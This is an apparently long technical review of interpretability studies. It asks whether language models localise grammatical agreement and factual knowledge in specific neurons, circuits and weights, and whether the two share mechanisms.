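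The layers may partly reflect the kind of answer each prompt required. A model might use different layers to produce a formula, a short phrase and a number even if it stored the rule once. Hase and colleagues have also questioned whether tracing shows where an edit will work best. The new method's success with instances doesn't show that the model derived them from the changed formula, because the method receives an instance along with the formula.

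In grammar, too, stating a rule differs from applying it. A model can explain that plural subjects take plural verbs, and it can write "the pilots are", but these abilities may depend on different weights. ROME's edit to "the authors" changed one application of the rule. An edit to the rule itself would have to change the verb after plural nouns that were not used to make the edit, while leaving verbs after singular nouns unchanged. BLiMP already contains the sentences needed to test this.

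## Is grammar handled by a few units in newer models?

Changing a grammar rule with a single edit would require a place in the model that handles the rule for every word it covers. Newer work comes close to finding such a place for subject-verb agreement. In one billion-parameter model, 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal. Grammar as a whole involves more units, and different rules mostly rely on different ones.

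### Two number units in an older network

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examined an LSTM, a type of network that was common before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and stores relevant information in memory cells. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", it has to retain the fact that "boys" is plural while it reads "near the car".

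Lakretz and colleagues set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested whether it still preferred the right form of the verb. Two units had a large effect, unit 776 only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, no better than guessing. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

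The rule by which an LSTM updates a memory cell shows how one unit can do this:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde C_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde C_t$ enters. To keep the subject's number, a unit needs $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0 until the verb. Both number units roughly follow this pattern. A third unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, and its connections push the gates of the number units towards those values.

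Losing a single unit usually made little difference when no other noun came between subject and verb. In those sentences, the LSTM could rely on a more distributed code, including ten other units, that tracked the most recent noun. These easy sentences resemble "Carl cures those horses", where suppressing one BERT neuron also left most choices unchanged.

A transformer doesn't have to carry grammatical number forward word by word, because attention can retrieve it from the subject when the model predicts the verb. Finlayson and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in transformers in 2021, and *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* lists their study among the evidence for specific agreement neurons.

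### The top 1% of units for 67 rules

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) covered much more of English grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, testing seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 BLiMP sets. They borrowed their method from brain imaging, where researchers locate a region by contrasting two kinds of stimulus. For each set, they ran the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through a model and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They then used a t-test on the absolute activations to rank the units by how clearly they separated the two groups, and took the top 1% as the units for that rule.

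One per cent is a lot of units. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each, or 76,800 units, so the researchers assigned 768 to each rule. In Mistral-7B, they assigned 1,310. As in the search for knowledge neurons, this number was fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how many units a rule needs.

The selection is stable, though. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each set in half, ran the search on both halves and found that 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the rule. As a check, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical. With these labels the overlap was 1.03%, about what chance would give.

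They tested whether the units matter by setting them to zero and measuring accuracy on sentences that the search had not used. They repeated the test with more units, with fewer units, and with an average activation instead of zero. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Units changed | New value | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
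| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The selected units matter more than random ones in every row, but the margin is small in the last two. Removing 5% of the units damages a model so much that it hardly matters which ones are removed. The last row is harder to interpret because the average was almost zero in five of the seven models, which made the two interventions nearly identical. The extra damage from random units probably comes from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma-3-4B.

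The models also differ widely. At 1%, Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.72, while the other five lost 3.9 on average. DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.76, less than the average loss from random units. The rules with the most stable units did not have the largest losses. A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error without contributing much to the model's preference for the correct sentence.

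### Why two versions of one rule look alike here and different in BERT

The two sets with the highest overlap, 86.05%, both test agreement between determiner and noun. One changes the noun ("that store" versus "that stores") and the other changes the determiner ("those horses" versus "that horses"). In BERT, the neuron lists for these two sets appear to share no neurons.

The two methods measure different things. Niu and colleagues' search scored neurons by how much they promoted the right word, and BERT's input contained no grammatical errors. A neuron that promotes "those" need not also promote "horses", so the lists can differ even if both words depend on the same information about grammatical number.

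Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead compared complete sentences, right and wrong. Four combinations are possible:

| | horse | horses |
|---|---|---|
| **that** | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| **those** | ungrammatical | grammatical |

A pair that changes the noun compares two cells in the same row, and a pair that changes the determiner compares two cells in the same column. But the t-test ignores the pairing and compares all the grammatical sentences with all the ungrammatical ones. If a set contains as many singular items as plural ones, the two groups have the same mix of sentence types in both versions. An overlap of 86% is then close to what we would expect if we ran one experiment twice with different sentences, so it is weak evidence about whether a model uses the same units to choose a noun as to choose a determiner.

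The contrast also can't find a unit that responds only to the number of the determiner, because "those" is as common in the ungrammatical group as in the grammatical one. Suppose a unit's activation is $ad + bn$, where $d$ is 1 for a plural determiner and −1 for a singular one, and $n$ is the same for the noun. The absolute value of the activation is $|a+b|$ when the words agree and $|a-b|$ when they don't. These values are equal if $a$ or $b$ is zero, so the contrast can find only units that respond to both words.

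Both results could therefore be true of the same model, because the units that respond to a mismatch may be the same for both versions while the neurons that promote a particular word differ.

### What attention supplies and what the neurons do with it

Neither method shows how number gets from one word to another. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, traces number through Gemma 2B in sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà replaced one component's output at a time with its output on a matching sentence whose subject had the other number. Each attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves its own information between positions. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb of any head.

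At the position before the verb, this head's output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. Neuron 2069, in the same layer's MLP, responds to that direction. The product of the head's output and one set of the neuron's incoming weights is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. Gemma has gated MLPs, so a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. When neuron 2069 is positive, it promotes "are" and "were", and when it is negative, it promotes "is", "has" and "was". One neuron therefore handles both singular and plural forms of several verbs, whereas BERT had separate neurons for singular and plural determiners.

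The direction also affects verb number in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took it from English sentences and added it to the head's output while Gemma 2B processed Spanish ones. The predicted Spanish verbs changed from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction changed them from plural to singular.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the whole route neuron by neuron in Pythia-1B. (This is a different Yao from the one who compared editing methods.) Their main test used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The circuit they found has three parts:

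1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12, at the position of the subject, respond strongly to plural nouns.
2. One attention head moves the information to the position before the verb. It is again head 7 in layer 13, which is a coincidence, since the models are unrelated.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probability of the verb forms. Some of them push towards the wrong form.

They measured the circuit's importance with the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. Let $G_{\text{avg}}$ be the gap after they replace the circuit's activations with averages, $G_{\text{swap}}$ the gap after they replace them with those from the other sentence in the pair, and $G_{\text{other}}$ the gap when the model simply reads that other sentence. Then

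$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

Normally $G$ is 3.48, so the right verb is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduces $G$ to 0.76 and the ratio to about 2, which gives a necessity of 78%. Replacing them with activations from the other sentence reduces $G$ to −2.29. The wrong verb is then about ten times as probable as the right one, and the sufficiency is 83%. This effect is much stronger than that of suppressing a number neuron in BERT.

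The circuit also worked on 80 examples from Wikipedia text that were not used to find it, with necessity of 73% and sufficiency of 82%. But Yao and colleagues point out that the 18 neurons are not the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. They assembled the circuit partly by hand, and they left out the MLP in layer 0 because removing it breaks the model. They suspect that this MLP computes the subject's number, in which case the 18 neurons mostly pass on and use that information.

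Dai and colleagues' search, which is limited to the position of the missing word, could have found only the last eight neurons at best.

### Early layers, late layers and training

In a separate search over the outputs of attention and MLP layers, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement mainly involves MLP outputs. For determiners and verbs, the selected units were concentrated in the final layers, much like the neurons in BERT. By contrast, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* that intervening in early layers damaged grammar most.

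Their study concerns negative inputs to the MLP's nonlinear function $f$. Most newer models use a smooth function that lets small negative values through instead of setting them to zero. An input of −1, for example, may give −0.27. Kong and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose inputs, over ordinary text, were distributed least like a bell curve, and set only the negative inputs of these neurons to zero. As a control, they did the same to the neurons with the most bell-shaped inputs, adding more neurons until the model's perplexity was equally high. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer.

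They tested grammar on BLiMP and on TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation), a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs on subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and words such as "any" and "ever". The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence.

| Test | Model | Unchanged | 1% selected | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSE | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
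| TSE | Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| TSE | Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| BLiMP | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| BLiMP | Mistral 7B | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| BLiMP | Qwen3 8B | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |

Two of the models scored close to chance on TSE. This result is persuasive because Kong and colleagues chose the neurons by the shape of their inputs, without reference to grammar. Still, the losses on BLiMP are modest, and Qwen3's scores fell much less than those of the other models.

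In interventions on four layers of Llama at a time, the earliest layers were the most sensitive. Changing only the first four raised the error on "any" and "ever" by about 20 points. This may be partly because an early disturbance passes through every later layer. Some early neurons may also help distinguish between kinds of function word. One in Pythia-1.4B, for example, gives very different values to words with similar input vectors, such as "for" and "the". A model that doesn't distinguish determiners from prepositions will make errors on many grammatical rules. These early neurons probably prepare information that the late units use for agreement, so the two findings about depth don't conflict.

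A model can also keep a grammatical rule during training while the components that apply it change. Pythia's developers have published copies of the models from many points in training, and Yao and colleagues used them to track agreement. Pythia-1B reached 99.0% accuracy on their test after 2,000 of 143,000 steps and ended training at 94.8%. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried number to the verb, and the head in layer 13 took over later. The number of neurons at the subject needed for half the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000.

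According to Kryvosheieva and colleagues, *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models* (Duan and colleagues, 2025) scored each unit by how much more strongly it separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one rule than for others, then tracked the high-scoring units through training. Suppressing those units raised the model's perplexity on grammatical sentences, which suggests that the model had come to depend on them.

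### One category, or word by word?

If agreement were a single category for a model, then determiners, verbs and pronouns should share units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that they do, to some extent:

| Comparison | Shared units |
|---|---|
| Two sets on determiners and nouns | 68.91% |
| Two sets on subjects and verbs | 40.29% |
| Two sets on pronouns such as "herself" | 23.10% |
| Sets on different types of agreement | 15.26% to 23.17% |
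| A set on agreement and a set on another rule | 5.72% to 8.23% |
| A set on agreement and sentences with an odd word | 13.33% |

The last row is a control in which Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. They conclude that agreement units mainly capture syntax, because 13.33% is lower than the overlaps between types of agreement. But it is only slightly below the lowest of those overlaps and well above the overlap with other rules of grammar. Some of the units that types of agreement share may therefore be responding to an unexpected word.

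Low overlap doesn't prove that two rules use different mechanisms either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement from five models, using nouns of different frequencies. Circuits for common and rare nouns differed in their connections only about as much as circuits from two random samples of similar nouns. Most of the circuits still preserved about 90% of the model's accuracy.

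A search for single units can also miss what rules have in common. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a direction instead. In 25 models, they averaged the final-layer vectors of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

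Li and Kim classified a new sentence as grammatical if its vector $x$, after centring, gave a positive $\theta \cdot x$. With $\theta$ computed from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, the strongest model, Qwen3-14B, separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than chance in 94% of the BLiMP sets. A direction computed from examples of one rule often worked on others. The direction also still worked when they computed it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so it wasn't merely a measure of how likely a sentence is.

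This is compatible with the finding that no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 sets, as a small example shows. Suppose errors in two rules shift a model's vector by (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). The largest coordinate is different in each, so a search for the top unit finds no overlap. But the two shifts have a positive dot product of 4 because they share four small components, so a classifier based on one would tend to work on the other.

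The shared direction is a weak signal, however. In the five strongest models, the successful classifiers averaged 66.6% correct on English, where guessing gives 50%. Li and Kim also didn't test whether the models use the direction by removing it, which Lasri and colleagues did for grammatical number in BERT. A general signal that something is wrong with a sentence also isn't a representation of agreement in particular.

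Comparisons across languages give better evidence that models represent the operation itself. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention heads that matter for verb forms in 29 languages. Within a model, languages whose verbs change with the subject tended to rely on similar heads. English resembled them most in the third person singular, where "speak" becomes "speaks". The researchers examined only attention and used prompts that read like entries in a conjugation table, so we don't know whether neurons follow the same pattern in ordinary sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found some shared units in Gemma-3-4B. The average overlap was 9.99% between English and Russian agreement but only 2.22% between English and Chinese, where agreement mostly works in other ways.

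The same head, direction and neurons handle subject-verb agreement for many nouns and verbs, several sentence structures and, in Gemma 2B, two languages, so the models don't handle it word by word. The evidence for one category that also covers determiners and pronouns is weaker, since the different types of agreement share at most about a quarter of their selected units. The evidence best fits a general signal for number, which partly separate sets of neurons use to produce a determiner, a verb or a pronoun. If so, ROME's edit to "the authors" may have changed only what that one noun contributes to the signal.

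## Do language models handle facts and grammar with the same parts?

Language models mostly handle facts and grammar with different parts, according to the studies that have compared those parts directly. Niu and colleagues had inferred from the similar localisation of facts and grammar in BERT that one mechanism probably handles both.

### Why similar counts and layers are not enough

A fact and plural determiners could each depend on four neurons in the top three layers of BERT without sharing any of them. Those layers contain 9,216 neurons, so two sets of four drawn at random would have a neuron in common less than 0.2% of the time.

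In Dai and colleagues' results, facts with different relations, such as Ireland's capital and the network that first showed Homeland, had similar numbers of neurons in similar layers, but two such facts shared almost no neurons. Similar localisation therefore does not imply a shared mechanism.

Facts and grammar involve the same kind of mechanism, in that a neuron responds to a context and promotes certain words, but this is true of almost anything an MLP does. The similarity also has no bearing on the comparison with the brain, where regions can be separate even though their cells work in much the same way.

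### Circuits for ten tasks

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle tested whether different tasks use the same parts of a model. They treated a model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that receives its output. A circuit is a small set of edges that is enough for the model to do one task. They looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen-2, Mistral and OLMo), using five tasks of formal competence and five of functional competence:

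| Kind | Task | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Maria said that | she |
| Formal | Words that need a negative context | The customer that the managers liked has | never (not "ever") |
| Formal | Word categories | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Formal | Plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults |
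| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital, | Paris |
| Functional | Comparing years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 or later |
| Functional | Identifying a recipient | Alice and Bob went to the store. Then Alice gave a bottle of water to | Bob |
| Functional | Tracking objects in boxes | The apple is in Box F […] Box F contains the | apple |
| Functional | Colours of objects | I see an orange textbook, a red puzzle […] What color is the textbook? | orange |

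Each prompt has a partner with a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" or "Italy, whose capital,". The model's score $m$ on a prompt measures how strongly it prefers the right answer to the partner's. To estimate the effect of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the method multiplies two quantities:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{u,v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{v}\, m$$

The first is how much $u$'s output changes when the partner prompt replaces the original. The second is how sensitive the score is to $v$'s input, averaged over points between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of this effect and looked for the smallest top-ranked set with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

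To measure faithfulness, they ran the model on the original prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the partner. If $m_C$ is the resulting score and $m_\varnothing$ is the score when the model reads only the partner, then

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

For example, if the full model scores 0.8, the partner gives −0.7 and the circuit alone gives 0.6, then the faithfulness is 1.3/1.5, or 87%. The circuits were small, averaging 0.71% of a model's edges for subject-verb agreement and 3.00% for colours.

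### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two circuits overlap by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of edges in at least one of them. If one circuit has 10 edges, another has 20, and they share 3, the IoU is 3/27, or about 0.11.

Cross-task faithfulness measures whether one task's circuit can perform another task. We run the second task with only the first task's circuit intact and calculate $F$ as before. If the three shared edges account for most of the performance on the second task, the first circuit may do that task fairly well despite the low overlap, but if they contribute little, it will fail.

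| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Most pairs of circuits overlap little, though more than the IoU of about 0.01 expected for two random circuits that each contain 2% of the edges. Grammar tasks overlap with each other only slightly more than with functional tasks, so by this measure the models have no single grammar network. The clearest groups are narrower. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a capital's country have an IoU of 0.43, and the three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects average 0.27.

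Differences in circuit size also lower IoU. Even if the agreement circuit lay entirely inside the colour circuit, their IoU would be only 0.24, based on the average sizes. Hanna and colleagues therefore checked how much of each circuit the others contain. Most of the other circuits contained a large part of the agreement circuit, but functional circuits didn't generally contain the formal ones. So agreement shares more with other tasks than its IoU suggests.

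Some of the overlap could arise because the model has to process a sentence even to answer a question about capitals. To test this, the researchers added simple sums and a task of repeating one of four random tokens, neither of which involves sentences. These tasks overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, almost as much as the other functional tasks did, so sentence processing explains little of the overlap.

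A common core of MLPs is a better explanation. Every MLP in a model belonged to every circuit, and almost all the edges shared by all the circuits ran from one MLP to another, at every depth. At this level, facts and grammar use the same parts, but every other task uses them too. Finding both facts and agreement in the upper MLPs of BERT is therefore weak evidence that they share anything more specific.

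The size of this core is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Removing the core lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10, but the paper also reports that the removal cut every circuit to half its size or less. Two circuits of equal size that share at least half their edges have an IoU of at least 0.33.

Cross-task faithfulness separates the two kinds of task more clearly. A grammar circuit typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another grammar task but almost none on a functional task, and functional circuits recover almost none on grammar tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, the five formal tasks formed one cluster. The two capital tasks formed another, which included none of the other functional tasks. The formal cluster also appeared when they built circuits from whole components or from single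 coordinates of the components' outputs, instead of from edges.

They consider cross-task faithfulness an important measure because it gives more weight to the edges that matter most. Even so, a tenth is not much, and a circuit can score well partly by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The only facts tested are capitals, and the method detects only processing that differs between a prompt and its partner. Two tasks could therefore share a great deal of the processing that is the same for "France" and "Italy" without the comparison showing it.

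### Filler-gap dependencies and capitals

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, also compared grammar with capitals, but tested a different part of grammar, filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", for example, "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. With "that" in place of "who", the verb still needs an object, such as "her". The study covered seven constructions with filler-gap dependencies, including questions and relative clauses. Its control was "Paris is the capital of", where the model must recall a fact about a word a similar distance back.

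Kumon and Yanaka replaced outputs one component at a time, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà had done for verb number. In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads (two in layer 7 and one in layer 9) stood out in all the filler-gap constructions, and the effects for capitals were distributed differently. Kumon and Yanaka compared these distributions without calculating an overlap, so we can't compare their result with the IoU figures.

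They also tested eight constructions that allow "any" or "ever", such as sentences with "no" or "if". The important components varied even among these constructions, so a difference in components between two tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles grammar and facts differently.

The three filler-gap heads also affect more than one rule. Multiplying their outputs by up to 1.5 improved accuracy on most of the filler-gap sets in BLiMP that had room for improvement. It also helped with subject-verb agreement when other words separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track sentence structure more generally. They didn't test whether amplifying the heads affects the recall of capitals, which would show how specific the heads are to grammar.

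### Is there a language network?

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) looked for a network that serves language as a whole, using a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language regions. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most reliably to the sentences. Setting these units to zero destroyed the models' language. Mistral-7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were set to zero. Across ten models, zeroing just 0.125% of units substantially lowered scores on BLiMP and two other language benchmarks.

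Hanna and colleagues object that the test may have found outliers. In many models, a few units have activations up to 20 times as large as the others in their layer, and even rounding these values can ruin a model's output. If the selected units included such outliers, zeroing them would make the output collapse even if they had no specific role in language.

The objection is strong against the zeroing but weaker against the selection. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the values vary. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves the result unchanged, so large activations alone wouldn't get a unit selected. An outlier could still be selected if it responded differently to sentences and non-words. Units with equally large activations that don't respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words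 would be a better control than random units.

The experiment can't separate grammar from facts because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails every task given in words. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs, finding specialised units in only some of the models.

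### Different neurons in the same layers

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared hidden MLP neurons, the kind Dai and colleagues had searched. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Five of the eight language tasks tested agreement, including subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement. For each task, they scored every neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between a prompt and its partner by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron, and kept the top 0.1%.

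Pairs of tasks within one domain had an average IoU of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. For language, the figures were 9.9% and 1.0%. In the smallest model, where each task has 1,311 neurons, two tasks with an IoU of 9.9% share about 236 neurons, and two with an IoU of 1.0% share about 26. Yet the neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers. These trained models therefore used mostly different neurons for different domains within the same layers, a possibility that a comparison of layers can't rule out.

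Han and colleagues also replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values from the partner prompt while the model did a different task. Replacing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points on other language tasks but by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, where they also tried setting the neurons to zero, the losses were 8.5 and 0.7 points, respectively. The selectivity therefore doesn't depend on zeroing.

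These results suggest a more unified language system than the circuits did. This may be partly because the models are larger and partly because of the choice of tasks. Three of the eight language tasks are versions of determiner-noun agreement, so three of the 28 possible pairs compare one version with another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that even different kinds of agreement share units. If each of those three pairs had an IoU of 50%, they would contribute more than half of the 9.9% average. More importantly for the comparison with facts, none of the 46 tasks requires recalling something like a capital city. The closest are questions about the physical world, such as whether charcoal absorbs light.

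### Weights for facts and weights for general skills

Studies of memorisation do test factual recall, and they compare weights instead of activations. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides the MLP weight matrices of OLMo-2 7B into components by how many inputs depend on them. It does this using curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change in a given direction.

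A made-up example shows why this separates memorised material from general skills. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on a different direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of only 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, averages 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore the ones that matter for few inputs.

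To estimate the averages, Merullo and colleagues recorded the inputs to each weight matrix, and the gradients at its output, over about 20 million tokens. They found the main directions of variation in each, written $v_j$ for the inputs and $u_i$ for the gradients, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. The matrix is then a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^\top W v_j)\; u_i v_j^\top$$

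The product $\lambda_i \mu_j$ estimates the curvature for each component. They kept the components with the highest products and removed the rest.

The edited model recited much less memorised text and got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but it could still find a fact in a passage it was given and reason logically. So recalling a fact relies on parts of the MLP weights that reading and logical reasoning need much less.

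This division is between narrowly and widely used weights, and it may not match the division between facts and grammar. Arithmetic relies on narrowly used weights, although it follows general rules. An irregular plural such as "oases" might rely on them too, while the rule that "those" needs a plural noun presumably relies on widely used weights. Running BLiMP on the edited model would test these two guesses.

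Recalling facts may also depend on general processing, even if general processing doesn't depend on the parts specific to facts. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised wrong answers in their training data. The circuits for solving correct examples appeared to be subsets of the circuits for producing the memorised answers, so memorisation seemed to build on the general skill. Those answers weren't facts about the world, but recalling a capital could work in a similar way.

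### What is left of the single mechanism

Niu and colleagues' claim holds at the level of whole MLPs, which every task uses. Some neurons may also be shared, since three of GPT-2's neurons for "himself" also rank highly for most factual prompts. But the claim requires more overlap than this, and the circuits are evidence against it. The parts that lead a model to choose "are" over "is" are mostly not enough for it to choose Paris over Rome.

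Their doubt that language models are divided like the brain is easier to defend. In the models with up to 8 billion parameters, the grammar tasks shared few connections, and recalling capitals was separate from both grammar and the other functional tasks. The larger models look more like the brain, but that result doesn't cover factual recall.

None of these studies examined BERT. A direct test would be to switch off BERT's plural neuron and give the model factual prompts. If that neuron is part of a mechanism that also handles facts, BERT should become less likely to name Dublin as the capital of Ireland.

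## If the neurons do not store facts, what do they do?

Some of the neurons that the search finds for facts seem to adjust the model's confidence, or push it towards common words, whatever the prompt is about. The evidence comes from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where the search finds several of the same neurons for facts and for grammar. In other layers and models the results are mixed, and some neurons are closely tied to one person or place.

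### What is a token expression pattern?

Niu and colleagues say only that "token expression patterns" can often be interpreted linguistically but match neither grammatical nor factual categories, as with the plural neuron's effect on "scattered". We need a more precise definition before we can test the idea.

In the last MLP, a neuron acts on the output almost directly. Let $a_i(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in context $x$, $v_i$ its value vector, and $u_t$ the output matrix's weights for token $t$. Leaving out the final rescaling, the neuron adds

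$$a_i(x)\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$$

to the score that the model converts into the token's probability. The first factor depends only on the context and the second only on the token. Every neuron in this layer therefore links a set of contexts to a set of tokens, whether or not it stores a fact.

The disagreement is about the contexts. A neuron that stores the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital should be active when a prompt asks for that fact, in any wording, and inactive otherwise. If the neuron holds a token expression pattern, its activity should follow the wording of the prompt or the word that is due next. The two hypotheses lead to different expectations:

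| Test | Stored fact | Token expression pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the prompt | The same neurons matter | Different neurons may matter |
| Use another prompt with the same answer ("James Joyce was born in ___") | The neurons matter little | They may matter here too |
| Suppress the neurons and ask about something that follows from the fact | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |

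The last test does the least to distinguish the hypotheses. ROME's edits mostly failed the symmetry and synonym tests, but models fine-tuned on a single statement also handle its consequences poorly.

### Do the neurons change with the phrasing?

For many facts they do, according to *Knowledge Localization*, in which Yuheng Chen and colleagues ran the search separately on each ParaRel phrasing of a fact. Dai and colleagues had kept only neurons that recur across phrasings, which hides how many do not. The new study measured consistency as

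$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{neurons found for at least two phrasings}}{\text{neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

and classed a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off. The researchers used the original search and two variants of it.

| Model | Inconsistent facts, original search | Inconsistent on all three searches | Average score, consistent facts | Average score, inconsistent facts |
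|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 60% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The percentages depend on the cut-off, so the scores are more informative. Even for the "consistent" facts, about four in five neurons were found for only one phrasing. The paper also reports a highly significant difference in score between the two groups, but the researchers formed the groups using that score, so the test adds no information.

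Errors in the search could explain some of the inconsistency. All three searches rely on integrated gradients, whose estimates matched the results of direct interventions only moderately well in LLaMA-2. Agreement between the searches is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

Erasing the neurons tests this more directly. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact. The erasure succeeded for that phrasing in 34% of cases but carried over to other phrasings in only 4%. For consistent facts, the figures were 28% and 30%. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings of an inconsistent fact raised success on the other phrasings from 4% to 40%, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and cut the share of unrelated answers left intact from 90% to 50%. The larger number of erased neurons may account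 for much of this damage, but the researchers didn't test this by erasing an equally large random set.

They also weakened the strongest attention scores on a prompt. This lowered the activations of the neurons found for that prompt's phrasing but had little effect on those found for other phrasings. They propose replacing the original thesis with "query localization", the view that neurons are tied to a query rather than a fact and that attention selects the right ones for each query.

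Under query localization, neurons still store knowledge, but a fact stored separately for each phrasing is hard to distinguish from a collection of token expression patterns. In both cases, a particular wording leads to a particular answer through its own neurons.

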